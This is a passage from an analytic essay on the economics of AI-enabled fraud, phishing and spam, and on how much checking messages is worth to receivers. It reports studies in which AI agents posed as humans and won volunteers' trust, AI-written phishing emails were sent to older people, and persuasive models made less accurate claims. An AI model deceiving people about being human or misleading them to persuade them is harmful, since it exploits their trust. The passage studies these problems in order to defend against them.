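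Cheap conversation also helps fraudsters who have little money. A fraudster with $10,000 who spends $20 following up with each target can make 500 attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the fraudster has about a 60% chance of going broke before finding a victim, so Herley expected small operators to stick to the safest prospects. At 20 cents per attempt, the same money pays for 50,000 attempts, which would yield about 50 victims. The fraudster can also learn from those victims what viable targets look like, which Herley thought was nearly impossible when such targets are rare.

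### Software that holds the conversation

Romance-baiting scams are a good test of these predictions because they involve so much talking. A stranger builds a friendship or romance over weeks of text messages and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run these scams, including 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking.

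In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff sent the early messages and built trust, largely from scripts. Senior staff then took over to extract money. Workers had to learn a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and they dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. A sender in Herley's model would behave roughly this way when each conversation takes a lot of labour.

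The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Three former forced labourers told Reuters much the same. But none of the insiders reported that software was running the whole trust-building stage. They said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model by the message.

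Wages for legal work are a poor guide to what such a syndicate pays. A coerced worker who handles dozens of conversations at once may cost it very little per target, so the savings from software could be small. We therefore can't assume that *c* has already fallen from $20 to 20 cents in these scams.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether software could build trust. Thirty-two volunteers enrolled and 22 finished. For a week, each volunteer got to know a person and an AI agent over WhatsApp, believing both were people. The agent made typing errors and delayed its replies. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

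This is a small experiment. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their ordinary work, so a professional scammer might have done better. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real scammer loses many targets in the first few messages. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Still, the AI kept up a week-long friendship with people who thought it was human, and keeping up that friendship takes most of the labour in the scam.

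The insiders said the final stage was too important to automate, and the researchers expect people to keep handling it. The syndicate would then lose very little when a target drifts away during the friendly stage, but it would still waste a specialist's time when one balks at the last step. Such a syndicate doesn't need an absurd opening story, because it can talk to almost everyone who answers and use the conversation itself to find out who is worth passing on.

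The other 2025 test stopped much earlier, at the first click. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters reporters to send AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each person got one to three emails, 268 in all. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, a rate of 4.5% per email sent.

The difference matters because Reuters gives the 11% alongside the security firm Proofpoint's finding that 5.8% of the test emails its clients sent to their own employees succeeded. Proofpoint counted emails, so the comparable figure for the older volunteers is 4.5%, slightly lower than for the employees. The reporters had chosen the nine emails that seemed most likely to work, which would raise the rate, but the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and may have been more careful than usual.

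Nobody in this test received a human-written email, so the test cannot show whether AI made the emails more effective. It also gives no estimate of *d*, since nobody followed up to see who would pay. If *V* is $2,000 and following up costs $20 per person, pursuing everyone who clicked would be worthwhile only if at least one in a hundred of them paid.

### What a personal profile adds

The emails to the older volunteers included little personal information beyond their names. More careful tailoring might work better, but most controlled experiments on tailoring concern political opinions. They compare messages from a model that has information about the recipient with messages from one that does not.

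In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) organized 600 short online debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated GPT-4 or another participant, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

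When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without it. This comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information shows what the information added, and the original paper reported a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04).

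Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* (September 2026) that this was a calculation error. They now estimate that personal information raised the odds by 49% (95% confidence interval −3% to +128%, *p* = 0.07). The best estimate is still a large gain, but each group had only 150 debates, and the data are compatible with no gain. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

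*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger sample, randomly assigning 76,977 UK adults to experiments in which language models argued for one of 707 political positions. Conversations without personalization moved people's opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added 0.43 points, about 5% more, and no method added more than one point. In the simplest method, the model received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Other methods also used data such as age and party in training.

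Other changes had larger effects. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models.

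Across these experiments, models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, but their claims tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy does not seem to have limited how persuasive the models were, though, since telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

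*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied preferences between candidates, which one might expect to be harder to change. Waldron reports that, among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about 10 points. These figures measure the effects of whole conversations, so they do not show what personalization contributed.

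They do support the finding about facts. One referee complained in the journal's *Peer Review File* that an earlier draft had only correlational evidence about which strategies worked. The published research includes a more direct test, in which the chatbot became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. The referee also noted that about a third of the effect remained after a month, and that nobody had measured behaviour such as turnout or donations.

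| Study | Participants | Outcome | Gain from personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | 900 | Agreement after a debate, from 1 to 5 | Odds up 49% (−3% to +128%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Agreement after a conversation, from 0 to 100 | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Lin and colleagues | About 6,000 in three countries | Preference between candidates, from 0 to 100 | Not estimated separately |

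The first two results conflict less than they seem. An increase in odds sounds more impressive than a fraction of a point, and the corrected interval in the debate study includes small gains. The tasks also differed. In the debate study, arguing an assigned side tended to strengthen participants' support for that side, except when they faced GPT-4 with personal information. Some of GPT-4's advantage may have come from preventing that effect, which would matter less in an ordinary conversation.

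Two other studies had findings closer to those of the larger experiment. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to a person's attributes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they warned against concluding from this result that personalization cannot work, since they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

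On this evidence, a profile probably makes a political argument a little more persuasive and might help more in some settings. But "without personalization" here means only without a profile. Even then, a chatbot can tailor its argument by answering the particular objections a person raises. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, although Argyle and colleagues found no such clear advantage.

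### Why clicks may respond more than beliefs

Unlike the participants in these experiments, someone who receives an email first decides, perhaps in a second or two, whether it concerns them and whether the sender is genuine. Naming the right contractor and building site can convince them on both points without improving any argument. This kind of detail is less useful in a political message, because the best case for a policy may be much the same for everyone.

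An average can also conceal a large effect on a few people. If personal information moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else at all, the average gain would be 0.43 points. A campaign might find that disappointing, but a fraudster needs only the one person. (The published averages don't reveal whether anything like this happened.)

Clicking is also a yes-or-no decision, so a small increase in willingness can lead many people who were close to clicking to do so. If willingness follows a bell curve and 1% of people click, tailoring that raises everyone's willingness by a fifth of a standard deviation would raise clicks to about 1.7%. But this alone cannot explain a large effect on clicks. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points is about a sixtieth of a standard deviation, and an equivalent shift in willingness would raise clicks only from 1%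 to 1.05%. Most of a large effect would have to come from making the message seem relevant and genuine, which the opinion experiments did not measure.

Actions don't always respond strongly to tailoring either. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants said how much of $100 they would donate to a politician. Making the politician's message appeal to liberals instead of conservatives increased that amount by about $2 more for each standard deviation more liberal a participant was. Clicks differed far more in the 2024 phishing experiment, but that experiment is good evidence only that relevance matters. It is weak evidence that individual details add anything.

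More clicks do not necessarily make a fraud profitable either. If fewer than 1% of respondents would pay $2,000, a fraudster who spends $20 on each respondent loses money, and a tailored message that brings in four times as many similar people quadruples the loss. Tailoring helps this fraudster only if it also makes people more likely to pay after responding. A fraudster who spends 20 cents on each respondent can profit from the extra responses as long as more than one in 10,000 pays.

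## Putting a price on the receiver's scrutiny

A fraudster with cheap software can afford to pursue millions of people who will never pay, and all of them spend time working out what he wants. The cost of that time is the number of messages they check, multiplied by the minutes each check takes and by a wage per minute. Checking is worthwhile if it prevents losses larger than that cost.

Suppose a household gets ten doubtful messages a week and spends 30 seconds checking each one. That takes 260 minutes a year, worth $173 at $40 an hour. If the checks remove a 1-in-200 annual chance of losing $5,000, they save $25 a year on average, which is less than they cost. If the household checked only the one message in ten that asks for money, and this removed the same risk, the checks would cost $17 a year and still save $25.

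### A second a day

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied this reasoning to the advice that security experts give the public. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user loses six minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. The calculation doesn't require a wage estimate, because it measures both the harm from the attack and the effort of following the advice in time.

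Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim to phishing each year, which lowers the allowance to 0.36 seconds a day. Experts were then teaching people to read web addresses closely, for instance to notice a numeral 1 in place of the letter l. Doing this for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, while cleaning up after phishing takes 2.2 minutes a year when averaged over all users. Herley priced time at $14.50 an hour, twice the federal minimum wage. At that rate, following the advice would cost 180 million online adults $15.9 billion a year, while the cleanup costs them $96 million. The stolen money adds only about $60 million, or 33 cents per adult.

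Spam shows the same imbalance. One campaign of 350 million messages brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox, as Herley assumes, and each took two seconds to deal with, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth $28,188, or about ten times the sales. If filters had let through only 0.1%, the lost time would have been worth about as much as the sales.

Herley concluded that people who ignore security advice often act rationally. He accepted that most advice does some good, but objected that the people who write it treat users' time as free. He valued an hour from every online adult in the US at $2.6 billion.

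### A hundred dollars of cost for each dollar earned

The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley made a fuller estimate in *The Economics of Spam* (2012). They put the cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants who advertised through them earned about $200 million, so spam cost other people about $100 for each dollar it brought in. (The costs are American and the revenue is worldwide, so a worldwide ratio would be higher.)

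The revenue figure drew on the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. The costs have two parts, which the economist Joshua Gans examined in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*. About $14 billion was users' time, at five seconds for each spam email that got past the filters and $25 an hour. Another $6.5 billion or so was what businesses spent on technology to keep spam out. (Gans gives the number of emails that got through as 900,000 a day, but this must be a slip for something like 900 million, since 900,000 would cost users only $11 million a year.)

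Gans asked other people how long they spent on a spam email, and their answers suggested one second. That cuts the users' cost to $2.8 billion and the ratio to about 47. Gans also gives the spammers' revenue as about $300 million, which would bring the ratio down to about 31. He also says the technology figure leaves out what security firms gain from selling their products. This seems a smaller problem, because only the firms' profits offset the cost, since their engineers could have been doing other work.

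Even a ratio of 31 is high. Rao and Reiley found much lower ratios for car theft and for pollution from driving. A car thief gets something valuable to sell, and a driver usually gets more from a trip than the exhaust costs everyone else. Spam costs other people far more than it earns spammers, so a measure that deprived spammers of a few hundred million dollars could save other people billions.

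However, a receiver can't use the ratio to decide whether to check a message. A fraudster whose message diverts a $20,000 payment gains roughly what the victim loses, so the ratio may be close to one, yet such a message is well worth checking.

Rao and Reiley also estimated that without filters people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They warned against taking this figure literally, and Gans points out that people would give up email long before the cost got that high. He prefers to see the $8 billion to $20 billion as the price of a system that lets strangers write to each other, and wonders whether it is worth paying.

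### The allowance at today's losses

Fraud losses have grown a great deal since 2009. The FBI received about a million internet crime complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, put reported fraud losses for the same year at $15.9 billion in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress.

We can turn these totals into a daily allowance by assuming that the United States has 270 million adults and that their time is worth $40 an hour. The FBI's total comes to $77 per adult, which is worth 116 minutes of their time a year, or 19 seconds a day.

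| Losses counted | Total | Per adult | Daily allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, complaints that mention AI, 2025 | $0.89 billion | $3.31 | 0.8 seconds |
| FTC, imposter scams, 2025 | $3.5 billion | $13 | 3 seconds |
| FTC, all reported fraud, 2025 | $15.9 billion | $59 | 15 seconds |
| FBI, all internet crime, 2025 | $20.9 billion | $77 | 19 seconds |
| FTC, highest estimate including unreported fraud, 2024 | $195.9 billion | $726 | 3 minutes |

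Including the time victims spend clearing up after fraud adds little to these figures. If the victim in each of the 3 million fraud reports the FTC received also spent ten hours on this, the allowance would rise by about a second.

Nineteen seconds is far more than Herley's 0.36, but it has to cover every precaution against every kind of internet crime. The $216 million that the FBI lists under phishing and spoofing would justify only 0.2 seconds a day. That figure is probably too low, because the FBI assigns each complaint to a single type of crime, and a phishing email that led to a fake investment may count only as investment fraud.

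The allowance is also an upper limit, because it is calculated as if the precautions prevented every loss. If they prevent half, it falls to under ten seconds. The FBI's total includes some losses, such as those from data breaches at companies, that care with messages would not have prevented.

A lower wage would raise the allowance. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, $77 covers 105 seconds of checking a day. People who earn little, or are retired with time to spare, can therefore justify more checking than the table shows.

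### Losses that nobody reports

The FBI's complaint centre supplies reports to the FTC's database, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice. The totals can also differ widely. The FBI puts reported losses among people aged 60 and over at $7.7 billion, while the FTC puts them at $3 billion. Age is optional on the FTC's form, and only about 46% of fraud reports include it (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). This may account for part of the gap. Congress's auditor, the GAO, has recommended that the agencies agree on a definition of scams and produce a single estimate of how many consumers scams affect. Both the FBI and the FTC have raised concerns about doing so.

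Unreported losses are a much larger source of uncertainty. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Dividing the $12 billion reported in 2024 by 4.8% gives $250 billion, but this assumes that people who lose their savings complain as rarely as people who lose $50. The FTC's own estimate for that year is as high as $195.9 billion. For people over 60 in 2025, it estimates between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) quotes the agency's admission that "the scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

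Whether Herley was right about a minute a day now depends largely on which loss figure is closest to the truth. A minute a day costs each adult $243 a year, three times the losses per adult reported to the FBI. On those figures, the advice would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every loss. On the FTC's highest estimate, it would break even by preventing a third of the losses.

### How much of the loss involves AI

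The FBI labelled 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as related to AI. These made up 2.2% of complaints and $893 million, or 4.3%, of losses. About 70% of that money was lost to investment fraud. The average loss per complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, so it misses the many victims who, as the FBI acknowledges, don't realize how far AI was involved. It could also include people who lost money in a fake AI company, even if a person wrote the pitch, but the undercount is probably much larger than this overcount. The FBI's figures for older complainants have no AI label for 2023 or 2024, so they can't be used to measure a trend.

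A receiver deciding how much to check doesn't need to know what share of losses involves AI, because losing $20,000 to an email is just as bad if a person wrote it. That share matters more for predicting how losses will change and for judging measures that specifically target AI. Based on reported losses, a precaution that works only against AI-related crime could justify less than a second of the receiver's time a day.

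### When the average is a poor guide

Herley's calculation compares averages, but the losses are very uneven. In 2025, 6% of older victims reported losing $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70% of the age group's reported losses, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). There were 6,769 of them, so they lost an average of about $310,000 each, compared with about $8,000 for the others.

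Expected loss understates the harm of losing nearly everything. Suppose a retired couple with $320,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $310,000. Their expected loss is $31 a year. Economists often assume that each halving of wealth hurts equally, and on that assumption the couple should be willing to pay about $111 a year to remove the risk. If one of them spent a minute a day checking messages, the time would be worth $243 a year, which is still too much. The checking would be worthwhile if the annual risk were above about 1 in 4,600.

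Their actual risk may well be that high. If the country has about 83 million people over 60, the 6,769 reports imply a risk of about 1 in 12,000. But many victims don't report, and many people over 60 don't have $100,000 to lose, so the risk must be higher among those who have that much. For people with substantial savings, a minute a day could be worthwhile if it removed most of this risk. Someone with $500 in the bank and no credit has much less reason to spend the time.

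Risk varies with age too. Dividing the FBI's losses by rough population figures gives about $13 a year for each person in their twenties and $93 for each person over 60, or allowances of three and 23 seconds a day. (The calculation leaves out victims who did not give their age.)

Differences between situations are larger still. The accounts clerk's $10 phone call about new bank details prevented an average loss of $400. Herley's argument doesn't apply to this kind of check, because the clerk makes it only when the risk is unusually high. A private person could similarly spend 15 minutes checking each of the year's four most unusual requests for money. That would take $40 worth of time a year, or ten seconds a day. Based on the FBI's total, it would be worthwhile for the average adult if it prevented a little over half of the losses.

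Some checks also protect other people, so a check that looks wasteful for the person who makes it can be worthwhile for the company. Suppose an employee spends three minutes checking and reporting a phishing email, and the IT department then deletes it from 1,000 inboxes. The report costs $2 of the employee's time. If it saves each colleague ten seconds, it is worth $111 before counting any fraud it prevents. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the company could use their reports to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, without overwhelming the staff who handled them.

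Banks may also gain when customers check messages. When Herley wrote, American banks generally refunded customers for unauthorized transfers, so a customer who avoided phishing mostly saved the bank's money. Refunds give customers less reason to check, but someone still bears the loss, so it should count in full when deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile overall.

A last problem is that observed losses exclude those that existing precautions prevent. Herley could find no evidence that a browser's warning about a faulty security certificate had ever saved a user from harm, and he treated practically all such warnings as false alarms. But he also noted that fraudsters did without certificates because a warning might put victims off. The warnings may therefore have been useful partly because they deterred fraudsters from using faulty certificates. Whether to drop an existing check depends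 on how much fraud would return without it, which we can't learn from current losses. Herley's calculation is a better guide to whether to add a new check.

### What training buys

Herley did approve of one kind of education. Some organizations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This takes little time from people who are already careful, and it reaches those who seem to need it.

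In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health. They sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months, after randomly assigning them to different kinds of training or to an untrained control group. On average, the trained groups failed the tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

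The choice of email made far more difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the hospital's vacation policy. A fraudster who finds a better subject can easily cancel out the benefit of the training.

The effect was small partly because most people hardly looked at the lessons. Over three-quarters spent a minute or less on the page, and about a third closed it immediately. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with. Employees who completed several non-interactive lessons were more likely to fail later tests.

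Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken their annual security course and whether they clicked. This evidence is weaker because this part of the study was not randomized. At $40 an hour, a 20-minute course for 19,500 people would cost $260,000 in employees' time, or 6,500 hours.

An earlier study by Lain and colleagues similarly found that lessons shown after a click did not make employees more resistant to phishing and may have made some more susceptible. Perhaps the lessons gave people the impression that the company's security staff were looking after them.

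Cutting clicks by 1.7 percentage points means 17 fewer clicks for every 1,000 phishing emails that reach staff, which could still be worthwhile where a click is very costly. If one click in 1,000 led to a loss of $123,000, the average per complaint of business email compromise in 2025, preventing 17 clicks would save about $2,100, enough to pay for 52 hours of staff time. If only one click in 100,000 led to such a loss, preventing them would save $21, enough for half an hour. An organization that buys training therefore needs some idea of what a click costs it, as well as how many clicks the training prevents.

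### Recognizing AI by eye and ear

People might do better if they could tell when software had produced a message, and some can do so with text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five frequent users of language models judged 300 English articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Most recipients have less experience with language models, receive much shorter texts, and usually judge them alone.

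Conversation is harder to judge. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human character, participants chose it as the person 73% of the time, which is worse than chance.

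Cloned voices also fool people. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. They identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Those listeners were paying attention to the question, unlike a grandparent who has just heard that a grandchild is in jail. Models have improved since all three studies, so people would probably do worse now.

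Even readers who could always recognize AI-written text would be of limited use in checking emails, because honest contractors also use language models to write theirs. If five experienced readers each spent two minutes on an email, their time would cost $6.67, and the clerk would still need the $10 phone call to know whether to change the bank details.

A cloned voice is a reason for suspicion, since relatives rarely use one honestly. The FBI recorded over $5 million in losses in 2025 from AI-related scams in which the caller pretends to be a loved one in distress. But a listener who misjudges four in ten cloned voices can't rely on hearing the difference. Calling the relative back on their usual number takes a couple of minutes and doesn't require the listener to tell a cloned voice from a real one.

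## Deciding which messages to accept, check or discard

A clerk who does not want to spend $10 on a phone call can pay the new account anyway or ignore the email. Ignoring it avoids any loss, but if the contractor was honest, the firm gives up the benefit, *B*. Suppose for now that a check always reveals whether a message is honest. The receiver's three choices then have these average values.

- Accepting the message yields (1 − π)*B* − π*L*.
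- Checking it, and acting only if it is honest, yields (1 − π)*B* − *s*.
- Discarding it yields 0.

Checking beats accepting if π*L* is more than *s*, and it beats discarding if (1 − π)*B* is more than *s*. The receiver should therefore check when

*s*/*L* < π < 1 − *s*/*B*

and should accept messages when π is below this range and discard them when it is above.

Suppose a shop gets offers from wholesalers it doesn't know. An honest offer saves it $20, a dishonest one costs it $2,000, and checking an offer costs $5. The shop should check offers when between 0.25% and 75% of them are dishonest.

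| Dishonest share (π) | Accept | Check | Discard | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $17.98 | $14.98 | $0 | Accept |
| 1% | −$0.20 | $14.80 | $0 | Check |
| 50% | −$990 | $5 | $0 | Check |
| 80% | −$1,596 | −$1 | $0 | Discard |

If an honest offer saves only $4, the shop should never check, because a perfect check costs $5 and is worth at most *BL*/(*B* + *L*), or $3.99. The shop should accept every message until π passes *B*/(*B* + *L*), or about 0.2%, and discard every message after that.

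The same rule applies to the sham survey and the fake $50 renewal notice, neither of which was worth the $2 it cost to check. If answering an honest survey is worth $1 to recipients, they should discard surveys once more than a quarter are shams. If renewing a real subscription is worth $30 to them, they should pay renewal notices without checking, because only 3% are fake and checking isn't worth $2 until 4% are.

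### How honest senders lose their audience

Suppose 0.3% of the $4 offers are dishonest. Out of 1,000 offers, 997 are honest and would save the shop $3,988 in total, but the other three would cost it $6,000. The shop is right to discard them all, even though 997 honest wholesalers lose a customer as a result.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can collapse in a similar way. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and 50% more to buyers. Every car should then be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. Lowering the price drives out more of the better cars, and the same problem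 appears at every price, so nobody trades. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money buyers lose to cheats and the legitimate business that dishonesty drives away.

Messages aren't sold at a price that could fall, but honest senders leave if too few people respond. Suppose checks are too expensive to use and dishonest senders keep arriving as long as fraud is profitable. Fraud would increase if receivers accepted everything, until they began discarding messages, whereas fraudsters would give up if receivers discarded everything. In equilibrium, receivers accept a fraction *c*/*R* of messages and fraudsters break even, where *c* is the cost of sending a message and *R* is what a fraudster gains when one is accepted.

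For the AI phishing emails of 2024, *R* was about $1.72. The cost per email, *c*, was $0.63 with a minute of human labour and $0.05 without it. Receivers would accept 37% of messages at the higher cost but only 3% at the lower one. An honest sender stays only if each dollar spent on messages would bring in at least *R*/*c* dollars when everyone accepts them, which is about $2.70 at the higher cost and $34 at the lower one. Cheaper fraud can therefore drive out honest senders even if the dishonest share stays the same.

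In *Information Congestion*, Anderson and de Palma (2008) call a similar effect among advertisers "Gresham's law of junk mail". If recipients open letters at random, the products that earn senders the most crowd out the others, even ones that recipients would prefer. If the remaining letters aren't worth opening, people stop opening any. They suggest this is why some people closed email accounts that were full of spam.

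### When senders respond to checks

The rule above treats π as fixed, but dishonest senders can see how often receivers check. Economists model this with inspection games, in which an inspector decides how often to check and the other party decides how often to cheat.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket checks on Munich public transport as an example. Suppose a ticket costs $3, the fine for travelling without one is $60, and checking a passenger costs $1.50. If inspectors check more than 5% of passengers, dodging the fare costs more on average than paying it, so everyone pays. The inspectors then collect no fines and have no reason to check. If they check fewer than 5%, nobody pays and checks become very profitable. The only stable outcome is for inspectors to check 5% of passengers (the fare divided by the fine) and for 2.5% of passengers to travel without a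 ticket (the cost of a check divided by the fine). Doubling the fare would double the number of checks and leave the share of fare dodgers unchanged.

In this outcome, fines exactly cover the cost of inspection. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost, although the inspectors were checking at roughly the rate given by the formula. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and got away. Fraudsters who learn which requests a company checks can also avoid being caught.

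For messages, the receiver takes the inspector's place and *L* takes the place of the fine, since catching a fraud saves the receiver *L*. As before, the dishonest sender breaks even when receivers check a share 1 − *c*/*R* of messages. The receiver is indifferent between checking and accepting when π = *s*/*L*. (This assumes that checks are cheap enough to be worth using at all.)

| 2024 phishing email | *c* | Share receivers must check | Spent on checks, per message | Lost to unchecked fraud, per message |
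|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | $0.05 | 97% | $4.85 | $0.15 |
| AI with a minute of labour | $0.63 | 63% | $3.17 | $1.83 |
| Written by an expert for one person | $17.29 | None | $0 | $0 |

These figures use *R* = $1.72 and *s* = $5. The expert's email loses money even if nobody checks it, so no deterrent is necessary.

In the first two rows, receivers lose a total of $5 per message. Raising the sender's cost from 5 cents to 63 lets receivers check less often, but more frauds then get through, and the extra losses exactly cancel the savings. The dishonest share stays at *s*/*L*, which does not depend on *c*. If frauds became rarer than that, checking would cost more than it saved, so receivers would check less and fraud would become profitable again. In this model, making messages more expensive to send helps receivers only if it raises *c* above *R*, which ends the fraud.

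Cheaper checks help. If *L* is $2,000 and the cost of a check falls from $5 to $1, the dishonest share falls from 0.25% to 0.05% and the total cost per message falls from $5 to $1.

### Would people behave this way?

The result depends on receivers checking less as soon as fraud becomes rare, but real people adjust more slowly. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), 196 people played a game in which some could steal from each other and inspectors could pay to catch them. A heavier punishment raises the cost of stealing, much as a higher *c* raises the cost of fraud. As the theory predicts, inspectors checked less when punishments were heavier. But people also stole less, which the theory does not predict, and they learned slowly.

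Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave inspectors more reason to check, which is comparable to lowering *s* or raising *L*. Among 200 participants, theft fell as predicted, but inspections rose, although theory predicted no change. These experiments support the prediction that lowering the cost of checking reduces fraud. They also suggest that raising the cost of sending would reduce it somewhat, at least until receivers start checking less.

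A third study, *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), simulates inspectors and citizens who imitate one another. In a very large population, their behaviour cycles: rare checks lead to more crime, which leads to more checks. The paradox in the title, that penalties have no effect on crime, disappears in smaller populations. A company that has seen no fraud for two years may be at a low-crime point in such a cycle.

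Receivers can do better by committing to a rate of checking. In one version of Avenhaus's model, the inspector announces a policy that others believe, and the other party obeys the law. If a finance department always checked slightly more than 63% of requests, nobody would send it a fraud that costs 63 cents to send, and its cost per message would fall from $5 to about $3.17. With this commitment, the department saves money when frauds cost more to send, because it can deter them with fewer checks. Against frauds that cost 5 cents to send, commitment saves only 15 cents per message, so the department may as well check everything. But once the frauds stop, every check looks like a waste of time. A written rule that the clerk must always call about new bank details helps because it doesn't leave the decision to someone who hasn't seen a fraud in years.

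### Imperfect checks and many senders

Real checks miss some frauds and reject some honest messages, which can greatly narrow the range of π over which checking is best. Suppose the shop's $5 check catches only 80% of dishonest offers and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. With *B* at $20 and *L* at $2,000, checking is best only when π is between about 0.4% and 3.3%, compared with 0.25% and 75% for a perfect check. The upper limit falls because every fraud that passes the check still costs $2,000. Even a check that catches 99% of frauds and never rejects an honest offer is worth using only when π is below 37.5%. When fraud is common and losses are large, discarding the messages may be better than using a fairly good check.

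Imperfect checks are also weaker deterrents. If a check catches a fraction *k* of frauds, receivers have to check a share (1 − *c*/*R*)/*k* of messages to deter fraud. At *k* = 80%, that share is 79% for the 63-cent sender and 121% for the 5-cent sender, who would therefore profit even if receivers checked every message. Fraudsters would keep arriving until receivers discarded about 85% of all messages unread, including honest ones. Cheaper sending therefore requires better checks, and deterring the 5-cent sender requires a check that catches more than 97% of frauds.

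The simple model also assumes that a caught fraudster loses only the cost of the message. Receivers could check less if the penalty were larger. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communications*, by Loder, van Alstyne and Wash, proposes such a penalty, a deposit that the recipient can keep.

When there are many dishonest senders with different costs and returns, the dishonest share still settles at *s*/*L*, provided that enough of them would send messages if nobody checked. If too few would, receivers can safely accept everything. Raising *c* then does reduce fraud, because receivers are already checking nothing and can't respond by checking less.

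Receivers also differ in how easily they can check messages. Those who can check easily do most of the checking, which deters fraudsters from approaching the others too. But this works only while fraudsters cannot tell the two groups apart, because a fraudster who can find out which firms call their suppliers to check a message will write to the firms that don't.

### Choosing which claims to check

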